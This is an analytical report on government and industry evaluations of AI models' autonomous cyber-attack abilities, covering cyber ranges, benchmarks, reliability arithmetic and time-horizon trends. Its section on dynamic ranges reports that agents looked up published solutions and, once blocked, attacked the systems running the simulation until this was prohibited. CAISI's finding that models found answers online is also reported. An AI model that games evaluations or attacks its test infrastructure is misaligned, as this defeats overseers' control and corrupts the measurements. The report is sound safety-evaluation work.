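OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a top tier called Critical. In November, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in that tier for cybersecurity. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

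AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk cybersecurity help. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security users and continues to monitor their activity.

### The unintended head start

A misconfiguration in Zero Energy made the test easier than AISI had planned. The builders intended the agents to start outside the protected part of the network and first break into the outward-facing machines. Instead, the agents could reach protected internal systems from the start. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as if they had already broken into the network.

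An organisation's outer defences are supposed to stop an intruder before any of the later steps. Because of the mistake, the Astra models did not have to get past them in the intended way, so their results don't measure how often they would have done so. The results are also weaker evidence for OpenAI's criterion, since an attack that runs from beginning to end includes the break-in.

The fault does not explain the rest of the result. The agents still had to get from that starting point to administrative control of the research systems, with the internal protections in place and no planted route. Runs on The Last Ones also begin with access to the network, so the fault makes the two ranges more alike in this respect. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it probably had the same head start, since the accounts describe the fault as part of the range.

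AISI designed Zero Energy to find out how models cope with a network that follows good practice, so the mistake worked against that purpose. It arguably also made the range more realistic, because real networks contain errors that their owners don't know about, and a capable attacker looks for them. But one accidental opening in one simulated network doesn't show how common such openings are.

AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version of the range. Some tests will start outside the network and others with an existing foothold inside it. If a model almost always succeeds from the inside but seldom from the outside, the outer defences are stopping it. Similar success rates from both positions would mean breaking in adds little difficulty. The current results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

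The head start may have raised the scores, but other features of the test probably lowered them. Zorz reports that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve these results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That description is reasonable for the models' overall ability, but the completion rate on Zero Energy could well be lower in a corrected version of the range.

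### An open-weight model catches up with June

A week after the Zero Energy announcement, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In July, AISI had said it would test the company's earlier Kimi K3 once the weights were public. CAISI published the first joint assessment of Kimi K3 that same month. It included a test of whether the model could turn a known weakness into a working attack, which is a narrower task than a range.

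Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges, all with stronger security than the earlier ones. AISI uses Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June 2026, though it is not Anthropic's most capable model. The gap between the two models is about four months measured to Kimi's release, or about five measured to the publication of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap it had measured in July had broadly held.

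Faisal's (2026) *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* describes the first of the new ranges, Doing Life, as a small company network that follows baseline security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 out of 10 runs there and Mythos 5 finished 2. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, Doing Life Advanced, but neither model solved Zero Energy.

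These scores support the claim that the models are roughly level, but only imprecisely. With ten runs each, the models could score 3 and 2 even if one were considerably better. The tie on Zero Energy adds little, because one model may have got much further than the other even though both scored zero.

AISI ran both models with the same scaffold and without internet access. It disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as Moonshot had released it. This made little difference, because Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. The models differ much more in public access, since Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5.

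Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost as much as successful ones and 3 in 10 runs succeed, each success on Doing Life would cost an average of about $140. That figure would be higher if failed runs tend to last longer.

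Kimi's results also show how much the best closed models had improved since June. Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed on Zero Energy, while both Astra models solved it in every run that finished. The comparison is fair only if AISI gave all five models similar budgets and the same version of the range, including the unintended head start.

If open-weight models continue to trail by 4 to 7 months, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. An open-weight model could solve Zero Energy sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved it. This is a simple projection from a handful of models, and one model in the July estimate, DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by more than the headline figure on The Last Ones.

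## Do other evaluators find the same pattern?

All of AISI's results come from a few ranges it designed with its partners, so a peculiarity of those networks could have exaggerated the differences between models. Other evaluators have tested many of the same models on different tasks. They also find large improvements during 2026, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the task.

### The same two models on other tasks

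Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment done with OpenAI, is the closest check on the Zero Energy result and compares two of the same models. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run that finished. Irregular also found a large gap between the two models, but not an all-or-nothing one.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
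| CyScenarioBench (whole attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Short challenges, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges, finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

CyScenarioBench is the most similar to a cyber range. It is a private set of scenarios that Irregular bases on real incidents. For each scenario, the firm maps the routes an attacker could have taken and what each step requires. Some environments contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees, some more careful than others. Irregular concedes that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

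GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If all ten count equally, that scenario accounts for at most 10 of the 32 percentage points by which the average rose, and at least 22 came from scenarios that some OpenAI model had already solved. Most of the gain looks like greater reliability, although Irregular doesn't say which scenarios Sol itself had solved.

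Solving a scenario "at least once" is also a weaker result than it may sound, because it depends on the number of attempts, which Irregular doesn't give. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of solving a scenario at least once in 5 attempts and an 88% chance in 20.

The same caution applies to the 22 short challenges, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. It succeeded every time in two of the three categories, so both unsolved challenges must be in the third, evasion, which covers avoiding detection. Astra also barely improved on Sol in evasion. In the other two categories, Sol already scored so highly that Astra had little room to improve.

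FrontierCyber uses current, real software and devices instead of a simulated company. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model has to work out how to reach it with no planted weakness to exploit. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown weaknesses that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database and one in a browser. In the browser test, the testers had turned off a layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to get past.

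Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but the difficulty labels are only predictions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the firm makes them before any model has tried the challenge, using features such as the complexity of the software and the strength of its protections. They were evidently a poor guide to what Sol would find difficult, because it scored almost the same in all three lower bands. The overall count is therefore more reliable than the large jump on "easy" challenges.

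Irregular also warns that two models are comparable only if they run on the same version of FrontierCyber at the same time. A challenge gets easier if somebody publishes the weakness between runs. Astra and Sol ran on the same version, but Irregular doesn't say when.

Irregular doesn't say who paid for the assessment either. It says several leading AI companies use its evaluation platform, so it has close ties to the industry. It has also worked with AISI on token budgets, so the two evaluators are not completely separate.

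### Short tasks improved before long attacks

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* covers the period up to late 2025. Success on the firm's hard short challenges was near zero until the middle of that year and had reached about 60% by late autumn, a rise Irregular attributed to better scaffolds as well as better models. Models still struggled with long attacks. They often chose sensible individual commands but lost track of the network, or didn't change course when an approach failed.

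The scores on whole attacks rose later. A summary of an Epoch AI article on jc-aiwiki (2026) lists CyScenarioBench scores of 0% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for GPT-5.5. Sol scored 27%, almost the same as GPT-5.5, although it came out about three months later. Comparing Astra with Sol therefore makes Astra's improvement look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI's models had already reached about Sol's level in April.

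CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has mostly tested shorter tasks. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known weaknesses in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

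GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, well below GPT-5.5 (41%) and Claude Mythos Preview (57%). On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 led with 71%, followed by Mythos Preview with 66% and GLM-5.2 with 39%. So which of the two American models is better at cyber depends on the task. Epoch AI adds that people also disagreed about them because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on many benchmarks were too close to the maximum to separate the models.

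CAISI also uses a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty to combine results from several benchmarks. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI found the same match on its own short tasks. This is some of the best evidence that the two governments' measurements agree, but it doesn't extend to long attacks, where AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind.

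CAISI joined AISI in testing Kimi K3 on a long attack, The Last Ones. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 finished 1 run in 10 and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 runs out of 10. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and no model of any kind had completed this attack before April. The range belongs to AISI, so the result isn't an independent check on AISI's ranges.

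Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. A model can evidently finish The Last Ones without being able to do this on a modern browser. That range mainly tests whether a model can find and connect weaknesses in a poorly defended network, so a high completion rate there is only weak evidence that the model can attack well-protected software.

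### Is it the model or the scaffold?

Academic studies are smaller, but they publish more detail about how agents succeed and fail. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 33 deliberately vulnerable systems. The agent solved 21% of the tasks alone and 64% with human help. It solved only one of the 11 tasks based on real, published weaknesses alone.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of PentestGPT, an agent for security testing, on three publicly available practice machines. The old version ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with a person typing in the commands it proposed. The new one ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did everything itself.

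Both versions always solved the easiest machine. On the other two, the old version failed all three of its attempts, completing 7 to 9 of the 14 subtasks each time, and the new version succeeded in all six of its attempts. The University of Virginia researchers can't say how much of the difference is due to the model, because they also changed the scaffold, the memory system and the human's role. They left out runs that used up their budget while still making progress, which may have raised the success rates. Solutions to all three machines are online, so the models may have seen them in training.

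In the three failed runs, the old agent had found clues that would have taken it further but kept repeating variations of an approach that didn't work. The researchers tried giving both agents a record of what they had already explored. The record didn't improve either agent's success rate, and the old agent took nearly three times as long to think at each step. These machines were probably too small to test whether better memory helps, since the new agent never lost track of its earlier work on them.

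The new agent, this time running Claude Opus 5, failed all three attempts on a longer target. It remembered what it had found but rarely moved from investigating the target to attacking it. The researchers suspect that planning limits these agents more than memory does. That would fit Irregular's account of the failures in 2025, but three runs on one target are weak evidence.

A good model may need only a simple scaffold. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) of TU Wien wrote one in 630 lines of code and tested it on a public practice network that resembles a badly maintained small business. In pilot runs, an even simpler scaffold, with no way of managing a long attack, got into the network but didn't take it over. With the 630-line scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash each took over the entire network in 3 of 5 runs. Happe and Cito concluded that such networks are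 now too easy to be useful for measuring much further progress.

Booz Allen ranked the models without a scaffold to isolate what each model can do by itself, so its index shows how they perform with very little support. The firm found that attack software brought a low-ranked model level with the leader, which suggests a larger role for the scaffold.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a test in which each model attacks a defended company network, both with a stolen login and without one. The firm repeats each test. A model's attack score depends on how far it gets, judged from the network's records rather than the model's output. The overall index averages this score with a second one for finding weaknesses in software. The attack score alone is more useful for comparing how well models carry out whole attacks, because the average can change the ranking. Muse Spark 1.1,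 for example, ranked fourth overall but had the second-highest attack score.

In September, Booz Allen concluded that only 1 of 18 models, Claude Mythos, could carry out the full attack. Yet its own ranking shows that Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 also reached the final goal. Claude Mythos stood out because it succeeded in every attempt with a login and was the only model to succeed without one. Several models could do it some of the time with a login, so the difference there was in reliability. The difference may have been in capability when models had no login, but Booz Allen doesn't say how many attempts the others had.

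By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models and counted three at its highest level of autonomy. Claude Opus 5 took first place after gaining full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login. Some other scores are harder to interpret because the firm didn't always have access to versions with fewer safeguards. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused its attack requests, so their results don't show what they could have done.

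Booz Allen, a government contractor, has a commercial interest in alarming results because they help sell its product for disrupting AI attackers. It announced the product and the index on the same day, and said that its techniques had cut attackers' success by more than 95% (Booz Allen, 2026). The ranking may still be accurate, but outsiders can't judge how much of it is due to chance without knowing the number of attempts.

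### When the network responds

Most of these tests use networks that stay the same unless the agent changes them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders that could strengthen the network and respond to the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6. Several of the researchers work for the security firm Alias Robotics and others for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks, so they too have a commercial interest.

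Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. A defender with access to every machine reduced both to zero. A defender on a single machine had little effect, and the attacker still captured 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 of the 30 on the larger one. The single-machine results don't fit the paper's headline claim that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%.

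The capture rates of zero are less impressive than they look, because on the larger network the defenders blocked the attacker by making every server unreachable. No real company could do that and stay in business. A useful defence would have to keep the services running, which the capture rate doesn't measure.

The researchers also used two professional training ranges, where the defender had a 30-minute head start. On the first, which simulated a company, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 delayed the attacker's takeover from about 4 hours to 12 but didn't prevent it. With a smaller model as defender, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

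On the second range, a military exercise, the attacker compromised no machines against either defender. But the defended runs ended after 7 hours and 5 hours, and the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the undefended version. The smaller model also put most of its defences in the wrong places, so they probably contributed little to its result. Each defender had only one run on each range, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

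The study also had some of the problems that AISI reported later in the year. In one run on a commercial practice network, the agent looked up published solutions, and the researchers disqualified 5 of its 19 flags. When defenders blocked them, some agents started attacking the systems that ran the simulation, until the researchers explicitly prohibited this. CAISI had found similar shortcuts in short tasks. GPT-5 found an answer online in three cases, and the older model o3 did so in one.

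### Which results can be compared?

The evaluators agree most clearly that newer models do better than older ones on the same tests, and that short tasks have become too easy sooner than long attacks have. They also agree, to some extent, that working without planted weaknesses is much harder. In Booz Allen's September tests, models of all kinds found a planted weakness in a small program, but only Anthropic's strongest models found a genuine one in a large program. The programs also differed in size, so the planting may not explain the whole difference in results.

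Evaluators agree less on how individual models rank. Booz Allen gave GLM-5.2 a higher attack score than Kimi K3 (47 against 38), but Kimi K3 got further on The Last Ones. Both tests involve taking over a company network, but they use different networks, scaffolds and starting points, so both rankings could be right. A ranking from one test isn't a reliable guide to which model would do better on another.

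Percentages from different tests are even less comparable. Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench is an average success rate over whole attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6's 41% on one set of undefended networks is the share of flags it captured, which includes partial progress. Booz Allen's attack scores are points for the stages a model reached, so a model could score 50 without completing an attack.

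Evaluators also differ in what they mean by "hardened". AISI uses the word for Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved. Irregular tested the same model on real products and concluded that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true because a network can follow good security practice and still contain mistakes in how its parts fit together, while a single well-protected product may not have that weakness.

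## How much of the improvement can reliability explain?

A long attack gives a model many chances to fail, so a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can finish far more attacks. Greater reliability could explain much of the rise in scores without any new ability. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be, and AISI's published scores show where that calculation leaves too much out.

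### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an agent must complete the n steps of an attack in order, and it completes each one with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. It then finishes the whole attack with probability pⁿ. The table gives the results for 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones.

| Success rate per step | Failure rate per step | Completion rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
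| 90% | 10% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 19% |
| 98% | 2% | 52% |
| 99% | 1% | 72% |

Someone who tested each step only a few times would hardly notice the difference between success rates of 95% and 98%, but over 32 steps that difference nearly triples the completion rate.

The success rate per step can also be calculated from the share of runs completed. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 out of 10 runs, which corresponds to a success rate of 96.3% per step. The newer checkpoint finished 6 out of 10, which corresponds to 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the number of completed attacks. Equivalently, the failure rate per step fell by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

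### Does the chain fit the published scores?

The chain also predicts how far an average run gets. The agent completes the first k steps with probability pᵏ, so the expected number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². At a 96.3% success rate per step, that is about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in AISI's April test. The difference comes from the seven failed runs, which averaged about 18 steps, while the chain predicts about 12. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time.

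Claude Opus 4.6 deviates from the chain in the same direction. It averaged 16 steps, so it would be expected to finish about 22% of its runs. It finished none of ten, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. The table adds Kimi K3, from the joint British and American test in July, and shows each model's expected completion rate, calculated from its average number of steps.

| Model | Average steps | Completion rate the chain predicts | Completions in 10 runs |
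| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 46% | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 |

Each model finished fewer runs than expected from its average. The chain predicts about nine completions in these 30 runs, but there were four. If the chain were right, a result that low would occur about 2% of the time.

The models seem to fail later in the attack than they would if every step were equally hard. The later steps may be harder. The token budget could also be responsible, because it stops some runs that have got far and might have finished.

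### Hard steps, retries and longer tasks

A single hard step could also produce the April scores. If Mythos Preview could do 31 of the steps every time but got past the 19th only 30% of the time, it would finish 3 runs in 10, its failed runs would all stop after step 18, and its average would be 22 steps. This example is invented, but it fits both published numbers better than the chain of equal steps does. In that case, a developer could double the completion rate by improving the model at that one step.

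If a model can never do one of the necessary steps, its completion rate is zero, however reliable it is at the other 31. AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones. That looks more like a missing capability than low reliability, because if every step were equally hard, runs would fail gradually along the whole route.

Retries have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices its failures and can retry each step once. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the agent fails a step only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and its completion rate rises from 3% to 72%. Retrying helps less if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

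Models have improved at recovering from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Better recovery makes a model more reliable over a whole attack, although older models may have been unable to recover from some kinds of mistakes at all.

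The chain also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 problems eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

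A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same first 48 steps when the task continued to 96. Longer input explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The effect could be much smaller in the strongest models, and results on arithmetic may not carry over to hacking. But an agent on a range also has to work with a growing record of what it has done. Multiplying a model's success rates on short puzzles may therefore overestimate its chance of finishing a long attack, and a model that handles long records better could improve at every step at once.

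### How much can ten runs show?

Small samples limit all these comparisons. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a per-step success rate of 92% to nearly 99% in the 32-step chain. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 26% to 88%, or 96% to more than 99% per step.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy also leave some doubt about its reliability. A model with a true completion rate of 74%, the lower end of the 95% interval, would still succeed in all 12 runs about once in every 40 such experiments. A perfect score in 12 runs therefore shows that a model usually succeeds, but not that it almost never fails.

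More runs would help. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%. A full run with Claude Opus cost roughly $85, and at that price, comparing two models on one range would cost about $7,000.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also let evaluators test whether the model succeeds at least once and whether it succeeds every time. If p is now the success rate of a whole run and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the probability of success in all k is pᵏ. With ten runs, these probabilities are very different.

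| Success rate per run | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 97% | almost 0% |
| 60% | more than 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

The first measure shows what a model can do at all, but it barely changes once the success rate per run passes 30%. Above that rate, the second measure can still distinguish a good model from a very reliable one.

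Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 of the harder short challenges at least once. In Irregular's tests of the newer GPT-6 Astra, that model solved 20 of 22 at least once, but its average success rate was higher than Sol's in all three categories. If the challenges were the same, which model ranks higher depends on the measure used. Sol may also have had more attempts.

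On CyScenarioBench, the firm's set of whole attacks, Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once and had an average success rate of 27%. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and averaged 59%, according to Irregular. The share of scenarios solved at least once grew about 1.4 times, while the average success rate grew 2.2 times. Dividing each model's average success rate by the share of scenarios it solved at least once suggests that the success rate on solvable scenarios rose from about 42% for Sol to 66% for Astra.

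Greater reliability therefore accounts for about half the gain, or somewhat more. The estimate is rough because the set of scenarios changed between the two assessments. It probably also understates reliability's share, because Sol may have been able to solve some scenarios it happened to miss in every attempt.

An average success rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly with the last group. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, similarly found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been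 independent.

### Can the scoring create a jump?

In a related argument about language models, Wei and colleagues in 2022 described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these gains might only look sudden because of the choice of score, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument uses the same arithmetic as the chain. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit if any digit is wrong. As models grow, their chance of getting each digit right may rise smoothly, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the apparent jumps became gradual curves.

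A pass mark can have the same effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying skill rises gradually with its size, but the result jumps from 0 to 1 because the test records only whether that skill exceeds a threshold.

The completion rate is an all-or-nothing score. Completions of The Last Ones rose from none with Opus 4.6 to three in ten with Mythos Preview. That looks like a new ability, but the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, which looks more like steady progress.

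Other researchers have found jumps that don't disappear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at several points during training on two sets of exam questions. It measured whether a model chose the correct answer and also the probability the model gave to that answer, which changes smoothly. Both measures began to improve only after the model's error on its training text had fallen below a certain level.

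*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a test of models that learned addition from different random starting points. When the models had to add longer numbers, their results formed separate clusters of better and worse performance, even with a continuous score, so a scoring threshold could not be the only cause of the clusters.

Critics also objected to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), this pattern would fall below their threshold for emergence, although the last increase is abrupt.

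A smooth score may also fail to measure what matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute depends partly on whether a score reflects mastery of the task. An intruder who has completed 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network, so a slight improvement that lets the model complete the last step can make a great difference to the victim.

These studies compare models of different sizes or stages of training, mostly on short questions, so they can't establish what happened on the ranges. But they show why a jump in the completion rate is weak evidence of a new capability until someone has checked a smoother score. That check is possible on The Last Ones but harder on Zero Energy, which has no planted route to divide into steps.

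### How fast are time horizons growing?

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability. To estimate it, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent may finish much faster than a person would.

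AISI applies the method to its short cyber tasks and uses a stricter 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

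Other estimates also show rapid growth. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did its own study of cyber tasks, which included testing with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's doubling time as 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019.

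| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data, May 2026 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. AISI's estimates of long horizons depend on its six longest tasks, for which it had few human timings. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not tell from them where it would start to fail. AISI also fitted its trend to only a few models, although the 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

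METR (2026) has the same problem with long tasks. It had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The latest model in its published list of updates is an early version of Mythos Preview, added in May, so its trend doesn't cover the models that solved Zero Energy.

### What does a longer horizon say about reliability?

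In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, the half-life. This is the chain of equal steps with minutes in place of steps. If this were right, halving the failure rate would double the time horizon without any new ability.

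On Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper found it was between a quarter and a sixth, so agents fail more often on shorter tasks than Ord's model predicts. The two horizons had almost the same doubling time, 204 days for 80% and 207 days for 50%. A falling failure rate would fit that pattern because it would lengthen both horizons by the same factor, but the pattern would also fit AI models learning to do harder tasks.

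Ord later changed position and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. This would be encouraging for a developer and worrying for a defender, because an agent that survived the early part of an attack would probably finish it.

Zhao showed that the horizon data can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed through a task. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and some tasks are much harder than others. The average success rate then falls quickly at first, as agents fail the hard tasks, and more slowly afterwards. The resulting curve can look exactly like one in which every agent's failure rate falls as it proceeds. Zhao also describes an anonymous study that used repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty and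 found that the failure rate instead rose during a task.

The disagreement greatly affects predictions of near-perfect reliability. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's, and the data fit both about equally well. Neither curve can therefore be used to determine the length of attack a model could finish 99 times in 100.

### How much does a larger token budget help?

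Scores can also rise because evaluators let a model work for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that success on short tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

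A low token cap affects long attacks most, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would therefore have produced no completions, while a single run of 100 million might have succeeded. An evaluator who used the lower cap could easily have concluded that Mythos Preview lacked the ability.

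Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon of the best models in mid-2026 rose from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month figure therefore partly reflects the token cap.

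AISI separates these gains into reach (the hardest tasks a model can solve), reliability, and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Despite the average gains, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found that performance levelled off at some token budget for models from every period it examined. Models with more training also scored higher at any given budget. In the April comparison on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could both use up to 100 million tokens, so a difference in the cap can't explain the gap between them.

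### Could reliability explain the Zero Energy result?

Zero Energy has no fixed number of steps, but that number cancels out when we compare two models on the same chain. The ratio of their failure rates per step is approximately the ratio of the logarithms of their completion rates.

AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes Sol as the control model. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true completion rate could be as high as 26%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's as low as 74%. Even at those rates, Sol would fail about four times as often per step as Astra (ln 0.265 / ln 0.735 ≈ 4.3). If Sol had only five attempts, a twofold difference in the per-step failure rate would be enough to explain the results.

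Improvements of this size are plausible. By the same calculation, the failure rate per step on The Last Ones fell by a factor of 2.4 between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, although that estimate is very uncertain. If time horizons double when failure rates halve, as Ord's first model implies, then on AISI's 4.7-month trend failure rates would halve in about five months and fall to a quarter in about ten. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months after Sol, so greater reliability could explain the result, but probably only if progress was faster than that trend.

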